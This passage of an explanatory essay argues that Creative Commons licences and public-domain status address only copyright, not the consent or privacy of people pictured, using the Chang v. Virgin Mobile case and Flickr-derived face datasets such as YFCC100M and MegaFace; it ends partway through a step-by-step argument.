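# The Creative Commons Fallacy: Why an Open Licence or Public-Domain Status Does Not Make a Dataset Private or Safe

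## What an open licence permits and whose rights it leaves untouched

The Creative Commons fallacy, named by the researchers Prabhu and Birhane in 2020, is the inference that because copyright permits anyone to reuse a work, the people in it have consented and the material is safe to use. It is tempting for people who build datasets, which are large collections of photographs, recordings or text, often used to train artificial intelligence. Someone who needs a million photographs cannot ask each photographer for permission. An open licence removes that need because it is a copyright holder's standing public permission to copy, change and share a work, sometimes on conditions such as giving credit.

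The best-known open licences for photographs and writing come from Creative Commons, a nonprofit that drafts standard legal texts and lets anyone use them for free. The licences come with code that search engines can read, and sites such as Flickr let visitors filter pictures by licence. A program can therefore sort usable images from unusable ones without anyone looking at them, but the licence tag doesn't show whether the people in the picture consented.

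### Copyright and the three ways out of it

In most countries, copyright arises automatically as soon as someone fixes a creative work in a lasting form. It gives the creator, or whoever later acquires the rights, exclusive control over copying, distributing, displaying and adapting the work. The copyright in a photograph usually belongs to the photographer, and the person pictured normally owns no part of it.

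Creative Commons offers six licences, all of which require users to credit the creator. The simplest, CC BY, requires nothing more. The others add a ban on commercial use, a ban on sharing altered versions, or a rule that altered versions must carry the same licence. The current version, 4.0, dates from November 2013. Creative Commons keeps no register of the people who grant its licences, called licensors, and does not check that they own what they license. If someone puts a licence on another person's work, Creative Commons advises the real owner to contact whoever did it and perhaps a lawyer.

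A work is in the public domain when it has no copyright, which can happen in three ways. Copyright can expire, usually 70 years after the author's death, according to the University of Vienna's *Public Domain Mark 1.0*. The work may never have qualified for copyright, as with plain facts or, in the United States, an exact photographic copy of an old painting. The holder can also give up the rights. A work's status may differ between countries. For example, works of the US government have no copyright under American law but may still have it abroad.

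Creative Commons wrote CC0 for the third route. Rights holders use it to give up their own copyright and related rights in a work. If a court finds the waiver ineffective, CC0 operates as an unconditional licence, and if the licence also fails, the person who applied it has promised not to enforce any remaining rights. The Public Domain Mark looks similar on a web page, but it only labels works that someone believes are already free of copyright, and attaching it changes nobody's rights. Creative Commons explains in its *PDM FAQ* that anyone may attach the mark and that it sets no standard for checking a work's copyright status first.

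People also confuse "public domain" with "publicly available". A holiday picture on an open web page is publicly available, but it is normally under full copyright.

### Four questions that have separate answers

A dataset builder can ask four questions about any item: whether copying it is allowed, whether the people in it agreed, whether it contains personal data, and whether it is harmful in itself. Only the first concerns copyright, and it is easy to find items that are acceptable on one question but not on another.

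American courts have held that an alphabetical telephone directory is too unoriginal for copyright, as Creative Commons mentions in its guidance on databases, so anyone in the United States may copy one even though it consists almost entirely of personal data. A studio portrait with a signed model release (written permission from the person shown) can be the reverse case, because the sitter has agreed to wide use but copyright still stops everybody else from copying the picture. A racist pamphlet from the 1890s may be free to copy and mention no living person, yet still be something a builder would not want to train a machine on unknowingly.

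Article 4 of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the British version of the European Union's data protection law (GDPR), defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, whom it calls the data subject. A person may be identified indirectly, through a number or a location, so data without names can still be personal. Biometric data are measurements of the body, such as the geometry of a face, that can identify someone. APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority, discusses them alongside the GDPR's "special categories", which include data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions or religious belief. An ordinary stored snapshot does not usually count as biometric data, but it typically does once face-recognition software turns the face into measurements.

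A publicity right is a person's right to control commercial use of their name, voice or likeness. Countries differ on whether they recognise publicity rights and the similar rights of privacy and personality, how far these rights extend and what to call them. This is one reason a single worldwide licence could hardly have cleared them all.

### What the clauses provide

*3.2 License Scope*, a unit of Creative Commons' training course, states that "Creative Commons licenses are copyright licenses" and lists privacy and publicity rights among the things they do not cover. This summary is broadly right but incomplete.

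Section 2(b)(1) of CC BY 4.0 excludes moral rights (an author's personal rights, in many countries, to receive credit and to object to distortion of the work) and "publicity, privacy, and/or other similar personality rights" from the licence. However, as far as the law allows, the licensor gives up, or promises not to enforce, "any such rights held by the Licensor". This waiver applies only as far as others need it to use the copyright permission.

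So licensors give up some privacy, but only their own. Creative Commons' *Version 4*, a record of the drafting decisions, explains that licensors should not be able to permit a use under copyright and then block it with a privacy claim. That reasoning does not apply to someone who gave no permission. The waiver was also not entirely new. Creative Commons' *What's New in 4.0* notes that it was implied in the older licences and that many people already read them that way.

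A builder cannot find other people's consent elsewhere in the licence. Its definitions limit the licensed rights to copyright and similar rights, and expressly exclude publicity, privacy and personality rights from that category. The licence also covers only rights that the licensor "has authority to license", and a photographer has no authority over a friend's privacy.

Under Section 5, the licensor offers the material as it is, with no warranty that it infringes nobody's rights or is free of "latent or other defects". A builder therefore cannot take the licensor's silence as reassurance. Creative Commons says in its guidance that a licensor does not guarantee having obtained model releases. Licensors used to give warranties, but Creative Commons removed them as of version 2.0 and declined to restore them in 4.0, reasoning that they would not solve the underlying problem and might well mislead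 users.

An early draft of version 4.0, shown in Creative Commons' *BY NC SA comparison chart* (2012), made users responsible for complying with other laws, explicitly including privacy, personality and publicity rights. The closest equivalent in the final version is a remark that use "may still be restricted for other reasons", which appears in an introduction that is expressly not part of the licence.

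CC0 also waives only the rights of the person applying it, not those of other people in a picture. The legal text from Creative Commons defines "Copyright and Related Rights" to include "publicity and privacy rights pertaining to a person's image or likeness", which on its own could suggest that CC0 clears every face in a picture. But section 2 waives "all of Affirmer's Copyright and Related Rights", and the affirmer is the person applying CC0. Under section 4(c), the affirmer takes no responsibility for "clearing rights of other persons" in the work, or for obtaining "any necessary consents".

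CC0 waives the affirmer's own rights for every purpose, including advertising, whereas CC BY waives the licensor's own rights only as far as the licensed uses require.

Few people read legal code, so each tool has a deed, a one-page summary with no legal force. The deed for CC BY, Creative Commons' *Attribution 4.0 International*, includes a notice that the licence "may not give you all of the permissions necessary for your intended use", with publicity and privacy rights as examples. Creative Commons' *CC0 1.0 Universal* has the heading "No Copyright", followed by a statement that anyone can copy and modify the work "all without asking permission". A warning that other people may hold publicity or privacy rights appears lower down, under "Other Information". Creative Commons' *Public Domain Mark 1.0 Universal* has the same layout and a similar warning. A person who reads only the top half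 of either deed gets accurate information about copyright but may well conclude that the work also raises no privacy concerns.

Creative Commons has been open about this limit. Its *CC0 Development Process* records that the drafters added the statement about third parties' rights to both the text and the deed after commentators asked for it, although Creative Commons had never claimed that any of its tools affected those rights. Elsewhere, in answer to a question about artificial intelligence and privacy, the organisation says its licences are "not universal policy tools". Users have to deal with privacy, research ethics and data protection separately.

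There is some reason to infer consent from an open licence. Creative Commons tells licensors to secure all necessary rights before they apply a licence, and suggests that those who are sure they have done so might add their own warranty. Some licensors take great care, such as New Zealand's government, which addresses photographs that might infringe an identifiable person's rights in data.govt.nz's *NZGOAL Guidance Note 6* (2015). It tells its agencies to withhold such a photograph or get a model release as broad as the Creative Commons licence they intend to use. A picture from an agency that follows this rule probably does come with consent, but the evidence for that is the agency's practice. An uploader who asked nobody can attach the same licence tag, and a program sorting by licence will treat the two pictures alike.

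### One photograph with three people in it

Suppose a photographer uses a camera's timer to take a photo of themselves with an adult friend and a six-year-old child. The photographer posts the photo online under CC BY 4.0, and a dataset builder downloads it.

The licence lets the builder copy and share the picture with credit, and the photographer has agreed not to use their own privacy or publicity rights to stop that. Creative Commons gives a similar example, in which people who license photographs of themselves may not assert a right of privacy to have them removed from further distribution. Giving credit can also add personal data to the dataset, because a builder who shares the picture must keep the photographer's name with it if the photographer supplied one. Photographers can avoid this by using a pseudonym, or can ask later for their name to be removed.

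Section 2(a)(2) provides that the licence does not apply where an exception to copyright, such as fair use in the United States, already covers the use. Read literally, this means that a builder who relies on fair use rather than the licence also loses the benefit of the photographer's waiver, because the waiver is tied to the licensed rights. This result is odd and perhaps unintended.

The licence means only that the photographer will not object to copying. Creative Commons states in its guidance that the rights of third parties "are not affected" and that a reuser must seek their permission for relevant uses. By smiling for the timer, the friend presumably agreed to be in the picture. That does not imply agreement to let strangers sell it or use it to train face-recognition software. The friend may not even know that the photographer posted it.

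The child is in the same position as the friend but is less able to do anything about it. A six-year-old cannot weigh the consequences of worldwide reuse, so any real agreement would have to come from a parent or guardian, and the licence has no place to record that agreement or even that the picture shows a child. The law is generally wary of children's agreements. Creative Commons says that in many parts of the United States, children who license *their own* work may be able to disown some agreements when they reach adulthood, although it knows of nobody who has tried this with one of its licences. It would be strange if a licence granted by somebody else bound a child more firmly than one the child had granted.

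If the photographer uses CC0 instead, they give up the copyright, the builder no longer has to credit them, and they also give up their own publicity and privacy rights in the picture, as far as the law permits. Creative Commons' *CC0 FAQ* tells prospective users that if their image is in the work, they "cannot later complain" that someone is violating those rights. Nothing changes for the friend or the child. If anything, the builder now has less excuse, because the photographer has expressly disclaimed responsibility for getting the friend's and child's consent.

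A photograph can be old enough for its copyright to have expired and still show a living data subject. Suppose the photographer took the picture in 1950 and died in 1955. Where copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death, it expired at the end of 2025. The friend, if 30 in 1950, would be about 106 in 2026 and has probably died. The GDPR doesn't cover dead people, though some places protect a person's likeness after death. The child would be about 82 and could still be alive.

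A work doesn't have to be old to be in the public domain. The *PDM FAQ* notes that copyright can also lapse where an owner failed to renew a registration, in countries that required renewal. And if the photographer were a US park ranger who took the picture on duty last week, the picture would never have had American copyright, and all three people would still be alive.

Nobody has waived any rights in these public-domain cases. Copyright expires by operation of law, and putting a Public Domain Mark on the picture would not waive anything either. So the living ranger keeps every privacy right that the photographer who chose CC0 gave up. Neither picture is under copyright, yet the builder has less clearance for the ranger's because no one in it waived their rights. A work's copyright status is a bad guide to whether other rights restrict its use.

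The builder may then add a collection licence, which covers the compilation. If the builder publishes the dataset under CC BY, each photograph in it keeps its own terms. Creative Commons gives the example of a database that it might license under CC BY while the photographs inside stay under BY-SA 2.0. The builder's waiver of personal privacy rights doesn't help users of the picture on the wall, because the builder isn't in it.

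### Permission that lasts and consent that can end

Suppose the builder obtains the friend's consent. Use of the photograph then depends on both the licence and that consent, which work very differently over time.

The copyright permission is irrevocable under section 2(a)(1). Section 6(c) lets the photographer stop distributing the picture at any time, but this "will not terminate this Public License", so anyone who already has a copy may keep using and sharing it. A user who breaks the terms loses the licence, but regains it automatically by fixing the breach within 30 days of discovering it. CC0 is just as final, and Creative Commons calls it "a one-way street". Permanence matters because a person who builds an encyclopaedia or a film on licensed pictures needs to know that the pictures will still be usable next year.

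By contrast, Article 7 of the GDPR, *Conditions for consent*, gives data subjects the right to withdraw consent "at any time". Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, but an organisation relying on consent can't simply continue processing the data.

The same article makes a Creative Commons licence a poor way to obtain consent even from the photographer, who did choose the licence. Whoever relies on consent must be able to demonstrate that the data subject gave it. If the request for consent appears in a document that also deals with other matters, it must stand out clearly and use plain language. A sub-clause about rights "held by the Licensor", in a text about copying, does not obviously meet that requirement. It is also uncertain whether the photographer's promise not to assert privacy rights could prevent a claim under data protection law, since the clause applies only "to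 the extent possible".

Some uses of personal data without consent are still legal. Article 7 of the GDPR applies "Where processing is based on consent", and the regulation allows other grounds, such as an organisation's legitimate interests, provided that the data subject's interests do not outweigh them. A builder who relies on one of those grounds has different duties, such as handling objections from the people concerned. Outside Europe the rules may be looser or absent. Wherever the builder works, the licence does not settle whether they may use personal data without consent.

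Copying makes the mismatch worse. Under section 2(a)(5), everyone who receives the photograph automatically receives the licensor's offer, so the copyright permission extends to every copy. If the friend has a change of mind and tells the builder, the builder may delete the picture, but other people who downloaded the dataset last year still hold it under a valid licence. Someone would have to identify those people before telling them that the friend objects.

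## 2007 to 2019: Flickr photographs in an advertisement and in face recognition

In 2007 a Texas teenager's family sued over an Australian advertisement that used an openly licensed photograph of her. The advertiser had found the photograph on Flickr. No judge decided whether the advertiser had wronged her. In 2014 Yahoo, which then owned Flickr, released a list of about 100 million openly licensed photographs and videos from the site, and researchers used it to collect millions of faces.

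### A teenager on a bus shelter

Justin Wong photographed Alison Chang, a teenager he counselled at church, at a church car wash and posted the picture on Flickr under CC BY 2.0, an older version of the licence that requires only credit. Chang was 15 according to *When Copyright and Privacy Collide* (2007), by the law professor Anita Ramasastry, and 16 according to Out-Law News. She had apparently agreed to the photograph, according to Spatial Law's *Where Did You Get That Picture of Me?* (2007), but neither she nor her parents knew that Wong had put it online.

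Virgin Mobile Australia was running a campaign with more than 100 photographs it had got free from Flickr. It put Chang's picture on bus shelters with the slogan "Dump your pen friend" and an offer of free texts between Virgin customers. The company apparently had no model releases for any of the pictures, according to Selling Stock's *Creative Commons CEO Apologizes To Virgin Mobile*. A few weeks after Wong uploaded the photograph, a friend emailed Chang a picture of the poster in Adelaide.

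Chang's mother sued on her behalf in a Texas state court, Wong joined as a plaintiff, and the case moved to federal court. The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, in *Chang et al v. Virgin Mobile USA LLC et al* (2009), listed four claims against the Australian company: invasion of privacy, libel, breach of contract and copyright infringement. The contract and copyright claims concerned Wong. The plaintiffs alleged that Virgin broke the licence by failing to credit him, and then infringed his copyright by continuing to use the picture. Crediting Wong in the advertisement would have answered both claims without removing Chang's picture from the bus shelter.

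The plaintiffs also sued Creative Commons for negligence. According to a summary by Lawrence Lessig, who ran the organisation at the time, Wong complained that Creative Commons had failed "to adequately educate and warn him" about what commercial use meant (quoted in Ito, 2007, *The Texas suit against Virgin and Creative Commons*). Creative Commons later said the claim was that it had failed to warn licensors that the licences do not cover privacy and publicity rights. Ramasastry expected the claim to fail because Chang had no licence with Creative Commons and so probably no right to challenge its terms.

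The plaintiffs dropped Creative Commons from the suit in November 2007. Lessig said there was "no basis in law" for suing the organisation (Creative Commons, 2007), and *Lawsuit against CC dismissed* (Ito, 2007) quotes him as saying that this was not a settlement. But no judge ruled on whether the author of a public licence owes its users a clearer warning.

In January 2009 the court dismissed the remaining claims because it had no authority over a company that operated only in Australia. The plaintiffs had argued that Virgin took the picture from a Flickr server in Texas, but they could show only that Yahoo had servers there and in California and Virginia. They had also argued that Virgin made a contract with a Texan, but the licence allowed use anywhere in the world and did not require Virgin to do anything in Texas. The court agreed with them that Chang suffered the advertisement's effects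 in Texas, but held that Virgin had aimed it solely at Australians. It added that the picture gave no clear sign of where she lived.

So no court ruled on the privacy question. The dismissal left Chang free to sue in Australia, which The Faculty Lounge's *Texas Right of Publicity Plaintiff* (2009) described as expensive. Ramasastry had expected her to win against Virgin because Wong "did not, and could not, give away" her rights. Ramasastry's view fits the wording of the licence, but the case can't be cited as proof of it. The case is better evidence that when an open licence lets people in any country use a photograph, the person pictured may have to pursue them there.

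People also disagreed about whether Wong had done anything wrong by posting the picture. Ebener (2007), in *Distribution of picture on the internet in US-law*, quotes Creative Commons as believing that no court should find against him merely for posting it, "however it was licensed". Ebener thought the answer in Germany would probably be the opposite, because distributing someone's picture there requires their consent. In the same discussion, the legal scholar Andres Guadamuz pointed to a European Court of Justice ruling that posting personal data on a website counts as processing it, but warned that regulators could never enforce this against every Flickr user in Europe. If Ebener is right about German law, a licensed photograph may already have been posted unlawfully when a dataset builder finds it.

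In its case summary *Chang v. Virgin Mobile*, Creative Commons says that anyone using a licensed work that shows people should first clear those people's publicity and privacy rights. This is feasible for an advertiser choosing 100 pictures, but hardly for someone collecting a million faces.

### How version 4.0 dealt with personality rights

Creative Commons began discussing a new version of its licences in 2011. One question, recorded in Creative Commons' *4.0/License subject matter*, was how to define the licensed rights to cover the licensor's own rights but not those of third parties, such as publicity rights.

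Under the first draft, from April 2012, licensors would waive some "ancillary rights" that could interfere with a licensed use, but the draft wording that Creative Commons (2012) discussed on its mailing list did not count privacy, personality and publicity rights among them. Creative Commons explained that it had long excluded these rights from its licences and reserved them to licensors. A photographer could therefore have licensed a self-portrait under that draft and still objected to its use on privacy grounds. Another draft, Creative Commons' *by nc sa 4.0 draft*, included a warning that users "may still need permission from others", because the licence affected only the licensor's rights.

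The drafters changed their minds in the third draft, which Creative Commons announced in February 2013 (*4.0 draft 3 published*), and added the limited waiver of the licensor's own privacy and publicity rights. According to Creative Commons' *4.0/Draft 3*, comments from the mailing list had led them to see "no reason to differentiate" between these rights and moral rights. The proposal to restore warranties failed, but it prompted the drafters to add a list of considerations for licensors and users before the legal text.

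None of this would have helped Chang, because under version 4.0 Wong would still have waived only his own privacy rights.

The change also came too late for most of the photographs that researchers later collected. Flickr users uploaded the pictures in Yahoo's list between 2004 and 2014, and version 4.0 appeared only in November 2013. In *Creative Commons and the Face Recognition Problem*, the researcher Adam Harvey (2022) reproduces sample records from several Flickr-based datasets. The licence links in those records lead to version 2.0, the version Wong had used.

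### One hundred million links

Yahoo released its list, YFCC100M (Yahoo Flickr Creative Commons 100 Million), in 2014. In *YFCC100M*, Thomee, Elizalde and colleagues (2015) count 99.2 million photographs and 0.8 million videos, all under Creative Commons licences. The team included people from Yahoo, universities, In-Q-Tel (an investment firm linked to the CIA) and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which does national security research for the US government.

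The download was a 12.5-gigabyte compressed file that described the items but did not include the pictures. Each item's record gave its uploader, camera, date, title, description, tags and licence, with links to the item on Flickr. About 48 million photographs also had geographic coordinates. Software the team used to label the contents found people in 11.3 million photographs, and the most popular tags included "baby" and "family".

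Thomee and colleagues had good reasons to use licensed material. Research groups often collected their own pictures and did not release them, so other groups could not check their results or compare methods on the same data. Some relied on a general notion of "academic fair use" and ignored the pictures' licences, which may well violate the photographers' copyright. Fair use also tends not to cover commercial work. The paper gives the example of a university spin-off whose phone app recognises products and displays matching pictures from ImageNet, an older and widely used image collection. The app would break ImageNet's terms and very likely copyright law. If every picture has a clear licence, academic and industrial researchers can work from the same data and know which pictures they may use commercially.

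The team also took the licences seriously. It recorded the licence of every item, provided rules on attribution, and reported that only 31.8 per cent of the collection was open to commercial use.

The paper describes the collection as "free and legal to use". That is roughly true of copyright for anyone who follows the terms of each licence, but the phrase is not limited to copyright. The paper also names face recognition as one of the problems the data could help with, and does not discuss whether the people in the pictures had agreed to that or to anything else.

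A headline in a journal of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, went further and called the collection "free and legal for all". Harvey argues that such phrases gave later dataset makers a legal smokescreen, and suggests that this may have been intended. There is some evidence that the phrases had this effect. The makers of FairFace, a later face dataset, wrote that its pictures came from YFCC100M and "can be freely shared for a research purpose". The evidence of intention is thin, since a team that wanted to hide the licence conditions would probably not have attached a licence to every record.

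Distributing links instead of pictures gave uploaders some control. If they deleted a photograph or made it private, people who downloaded the list later could not get it from Flickr. But Thomee and colleagues were already copying the files to cloud storage so that the dataset would remain "accessible and intact for years to come". Researchers need a stable dataset to compare results, but with these copies, deleting a photograph from Flickr no longer removes it from the dataset.

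### From photo albums to face datasets

The largest face collections used to belong to companies. *Origins and Endpoints of Image Training Datasets Created "In the Wild"* (Harvey, 2021) cites reports that Google had more than 200 million images of 8 million people and Facebook had 500 million images of 10 million people, all closed to outside researchers. Researchers at the University of Washington used YFCC100M to build a public alternative called MegaFace. They downloaded the linked photographs, used software to find the faces, and released the results as a test for face-recognition systems.

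Published sizes for MegaFace vary, partly because there were two versions and partly because some people count faces and others count photographs. The original benchmark had 1 million faces, according to the original paper as Harvey quotes it. The larger second version had 4,753,320 faces, cropped from 3,311,471 photographs. Harvey sometimes gives 3.7 million photographs, which matches neither version.

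The larger version sorts its faces into 672,057 identities, or about seven faces each. Its photographs came from only 48,383 Flickr accounts, an average of 68 per account. Personal albums suit this work because they tend to show the same relatives and friends repeatedly, so software can learn what stays constant in a face as the lighting, angle and age change.

MegaFace was one of many such collections, and the table lists the main ones that Harvey describes. Where his summary and detailed entries give different sizes, the table gives the figure from the detailed entry. He dates FFHQ to both 2016 and 2018, but 2016 can't be right because its makers collected at least some of the pictures in October 2018.

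| Dataset | Year | Size | Purpose | Source of the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoFaces | 2014 | 3,142,810 images | Estimating ethnicity | Flickr |
| PIPA | 2015 | About 60,000 face images of 2,000 people | Recognising people in photo albums | Flickr |
| MegaFace | 2016 | 4,753,320 faces (second version) | Testing and training face recognition | YFCC100M |
| Who Goes There | 2016 | 2,106,478 images | Estimating ancestral origin | YFCC100M |
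| IJB-C | 2017 | 21,294 images and 11,799 videos | Testing face recognition for US intelligence agencies | Flickr, Wikimedia, YouTube |
| FFHQ | 2018 | 70,000 images | Generating artificial faces | Flickr |
| Diversity in Faces | 2019 | About 1 million faces | Reducing bias in face recognition | YFCC100M |
| FairFace | 2019 | 108,501 images | Face recognition balanced by race | Mostly YFCC100M |
| DiveFace | 2019 | 139,677 images | Face recognition balanced by gender and ethnicity | MegaFace |
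| Flickr Diverse Faces | 2019 | 1.5 million faces | Making faces anonymous | YFCC100M |

Some of these purposes were admirable. The makers of Flickr Diverse Faces wanted to protect people in pictures by replacing their faces with invented ones. IBM made Diversity in Faces because earlier collections consisted overwhelmingly of light-skinned men, and systems trained on unbalanced data tend to make more mistakes with everyone else. IBM took a million more faces and recorded their proportions, symmetry and skin colour, with estimates of age and gender. Its team checked the licences and wrote that it downloaded a picture "only if the license type was Creative Commons". The ten most common tags on the pictures that passed the check included "party", "family", "wedding" and "friends".

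IBM's check is a clear example of the Creative Commons fallacy. The team carefully checked a genuine issue, but it concerned the photographers rather than the people photographed.

Other teams were less careful about copyright too. Of the photographs in MegaFace, 69 per cent had licences that prohibited commercial use, and all had licences that required credit, but MegaFace credited nobody. Harvey counts this as 3,311,471 violations, which is probably too confident, since the licence conditions do not apply to copying that fair use already covers. But a team that relies on fair use can't also cite the licence as the reason its dataset is legal.

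Licence information was also often lost when researchers built one dataset from another. YFCC100M includes a licence for each picture. The records in MegaFace contain the position of the face, a link to the image file and the coordinates of points on the face, but no licence. DiveFace, which took its pictures from MegaFace, consists of lists of file names sorted by gender and three broad ethnic groups. Someone who downloaded DiveFace would not learn from it that most of the photographers had prohibited both commercial use and altered versions.

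A public records request by Kashmir Hill, a *New York Times* reporter, produced a list of organisations that had asked to download MegaFace, including Google, Facebook, Huawei, Samsung and the surveillance-camera maker Hikvision. According to Harvey, the request also showed that the Turkish and Danish police, the defence contractor Northrop Grumman and the founder of Clearview AI, a company that sells face searches, had used the dataset. A download request does not prove that a company built the photographs into a product, and many of these groups may only have wanted to measure their software against a public test. Even so, probably few of the people who licensed their wedding pictures for non-commercial use expected organisations like these to use them.

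### When crediting the photographer exposes someone

Harvey argues that makers of face datasets violate the licence's credit requirement if they omit the photographer's name, but if they include it, they put a real name next to facial measurements, which he believes violates the GDPR. NVIDIA's FFHQ dataset includes the coordinates of 68 points on each face and the uploader's name, where the uploader supplied one. MegaFace includes similar points but omits the credit. Harvey acknowledges that nobody has tested his argument in court.

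A photo credit identifies the person shown most reliably in self-portraits, where the photographer is also the subject. In most other pictures, it names someone else. Crediting Wong for the photograph of Chang would not have revealed who she was, and a program that used credits as face labels would have labelled her face "Justin Wong".

In MegaFace, the photographer and the person shown must usually be different people. The dataset has 672,057 identities, drawn from the albums of 48,383 account holders. If every account holder appeared in their own albums, and each identity were a different person, account holders would make up about 7 per cent of the people in the dataset. The other 93 per cent would appear in photographs uploaded under somebody else's name. The true proportions are uncertain, because the dataset may count one person as several identities if they appear in several albums.

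A photographer's name can help identify the people in a photograph. The surname may point to a single family, and the credit may lead to a Flickr page where captions, dates and places help to identify them. Since the GDPR also covers indirect identification, the photographer's name may matter to a friend or child in the picture. The risk is lower when the uploader used a nickname, as many Flickr users do.

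The GDPR definition of biometric data that Harvey quotes doesn't mention names, which is a further difficulty for the claim that adding a name is what breaks the law. Under that definition, data are biometric if they result from technical processing of someone's physical characteristics and "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. Whether 68 points on a face are biometric data therefore depends on whether they are enough to single somebody out, not on whether the photographer's name appears beside them. Leaving out the credit did not clearly make MegaFace comply with the GDPR, and it probably broke the licences.

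A dataset maker can also avoid part of the dilemma by giving credit through a link. Harvey quotes Creative Commons guidance that accepts a link to a page with the attribution details as sometimes enough. The name then stays out of the dataset file, though anyone can find it by following the link. The links in MegaFace and in COCO, a Microsoft-backed dataset for recognising everyday objects, don't provide this credit because they lead straight to the image file, which doesn't show who made it.

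Removing the credit can also harm the people it might seem to protect. Harvey helped build Exposing.ai, a website where people can search several datasets for their pictures by Flickr username or photo address. This works only if a dataset's records link each picture to its source. FairFace's records give only a file name, an age group, a gender and a race, so photographers can't search it for their own work and warn the people they photographed.

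IJB-C is the plainest example of real names attached to faces, because it deliberately lists the full names of its 3,531 subjects for reasons unrelated to attribution. Many of them are activists, artists, journalists and foreign politicians. Its makers found suitable people partly through organisations that upload well-labelled videos to YouTube, such as the World Economic Forum. Someone who had given a public talk could end up in a test set for intelligence agencies because the organiser had put an open licence on the recording.

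### Disclosure in 2019 and the copies that remained

Most people in these collections had no way of knowing about them until journalists reported on them. NBC News covered Diversity in Faces in March 2019. In October the *New York Times* published an article on MegaFace headlined "How Photos of Your Kids Are Powering Surveillance Technology". Brett Gaylor, a Canadian filmmaker, found his honeymoon photographs in both datasets and made a film about it. The reports led to a public statement from Creative Commons and to lawsuits in Illinois.

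One defence of the datasets, which has some merit, is that Flickr users opted in by choosing an open licence. Harvey estimates that only about 2.3 per cent of the photographs on Flickr have a Creative Commons licence, so the people who used one had done something unusual, and the licence does invite strangers to copy their work. Creative Commons had never promised that only hobbyists or encyclopaedia editors would do so.

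But even uploaders agreed to less than this defence requires, because most of the photographs in MegaFace came with a ban on commercial use. Uploaders were also making a decision about copying, and many chose their licence years before anyone could easily run face-recognition software over millions of albums, so they could hardly have considered that use. The defence fails completely for everyone else in the pictures. Chang did not opt in to anything when Wong chose a licence, and on the rough estimate above, about nine in ten of the people in MegaFace were in her position.

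Several datasets then went offline. IBM withdrew Diversity in Faces in 2019, the year it was released. According to documents that Harvey cites, the University of Washington stopped distributing MegaFace within days of the *New York Times* article, but did not announce that it had retired the dataset until around June 2020. Others disappeared without explanation. By February 2022 the page for Who Goes There returned an error, and the page for GeoFaces displayed a message that there was nothing to see. Harvey suspects that their makers gave no reasons because an explanation might look like an admission.

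Withdrawing a dataset did not always stop people from obtaining or using it. Harvey reports that several retracted datasets soon reappeared as torrents (files that users share directly with one another) or in new repositories on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The University of California, Berkeley, had stopped distributing PIPA by January 2020, but the Max Planck Institute in Germany still let anyone download it. Organisations that had already obtained MegaFace kept their copies, and any software they had trained on it continued to work.

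Removing a photograph from Flickr did not remove it from FFHQ. When Harvey checked, about 5,000 of the dataset's 70,000 images were no longer on Flickr. NVIDIA offered to remove pictures on request, but Harvey found no sign that it had ever removed one, and the company did not answer an email asking whether anyone had requested it. The offer also helps only people who have heard of FFHQ, and few strangers who appear in someone else's holiday photographs will have.

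Hugging Face, a company that distributes datasets and AI models, had made FairFace available through its software, so programmers could load the faces without seeing a page about where they came from. It also hosted numerical representations of all 108,501 faces, of the kind software uses to compare faces. After a complaint, the company removed both within hours. In 2022, anyone could still get the pictures from the original FairFace page on GitHub.

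## 2019 to 2023: the fallacy is named, argued over and tested in court

On 12 March 2019 NBC News reported that IBM had built its Diversity in Faces dataset from a million Flickr photographs, and some of the photographers were dismayed. Many or all of them had used Creative Commons licences, so Creative Commons had to explain what those licences allowed. Prabhu and Birhane named the fallacy in 2020. By then an Illinois man whose photographs were in the dataset had sued IBM.

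### Creative Commons' reply

Creative Commons replied the day after the NBC report with *Use and Fair Use*, which said that "fair use allows all types of content to be used freely" and that people collect all types of content every day to train AI. If fair use covers training, a developer doesn't need a licence, and a photographer who prohibited commercial use has no more control over it than one who chose CC BY. The claim was too broad, because fair use in American law depends on the details of each use, and many countries have no equivalent. Even so, a stricter licence might not keep a picture out of a training set.

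Creative Commons said that its licences do one job very well, "unlocking restrictive copyright", but that copyright is poorly suited to regulating online surveillance, settling ethical questions about AI research or protecting people's privacy. It thought those issues belonged to public policy, and that good solutions would consider both the law and the norms of people who share their work. It was also contacting IBM to ask how the company had used the pictures and to pass on its community's concerns, but did not accuse IBM of breaking any licence.

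Copyright protects privacy badly because only the copyright holder can enforce it. To get her picture off a bus shelter through copyright, Alison Chang would have needed Justin Wong to sue for her.

Creative Commons wants people to keep using its licences, so it has an interest in saying that they work and that somebody else should fix the problem. But its statement is consistent with the licences' legal text, which already left other people's privacy rights unaffected long before IBM built its dataset. The reference to "public policy" also had a basis in existing law, because Illinois had passed a law on face measurements in 2008.

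Creative Commons has not extended its licences to other people's privacy since then. In June 2025 it announced CC signals, a proposed set of standard statements that the holder of a data collection can use to ask AI developers for something in return, such as credit or a contribution. The holder chooses the signal, as a photographer chooses a licence, so a signal would be no better evidence than a licence that the people in the data had agreed.

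### One paragraph in a wider audit

In *Large Datasets* (2020), Vinay Prabhu of UnifyID, a technology company, and Abeba Birhane of University College Dublin examined the huge picture collections that researchers use to train computers to recognise objects and people. Licences were a small part of the paper, which concentrated on ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million images.

They ran software over a widely used part of ImageNet, about 1.2 million images, to estimate the age and gender of the people in it and to score pictures for nudity. They then used the results to compile by hand a list of pornographic and voyeuristic pictures, including some taken up women's skirts or on beaches. Using face-search websites, they identified some of the people, mostly women, including teachers and medical professionals. They also found racial slurs among the labels in Tiny Images, a collection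 of 79 million pictures. Its makers withdrew the collection after the press covered an early version of the paper.

Prabhu and Birhane took their standard, informed consent, from medical and psychological research, where it became the rule after the crimes of Nazi experimenters. They wanted ethics boards to review how every large dataset is made.

Prabhu and Birhane discuss the Creative Commons fallacy in one paragraph of their paper. They begin with Chang's case and state that a licence "addresses only copyright issues", not privacy or consent to training. They write that the makers of many datasets, including Google's Open Images, had nonetheless treated the licences as a "free for all, consent-included green flag". They call this "fundamentally fallacious" and support their view by quoting Creative Commons' 2019 statement and citing the deletion of MegaFace and Diversity in Faces after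 outside investigations.

The paragraph covers consent and privacy, not slurs or pornography. The rest of the paper gives plenty of reason not to assume that pictures are harmless because anyone may copy them, but most of the offensive material it describes came from ImageNet and Tiny Images, whose makers collected pictures from across the web without selecting them by licence.

### The argument step by step

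Prabhu and Birhane left some steps unstated. Written out in full, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A Creative Commons licence gives permission under copyright, and licensors can waive only their own privacy and publicity rights.
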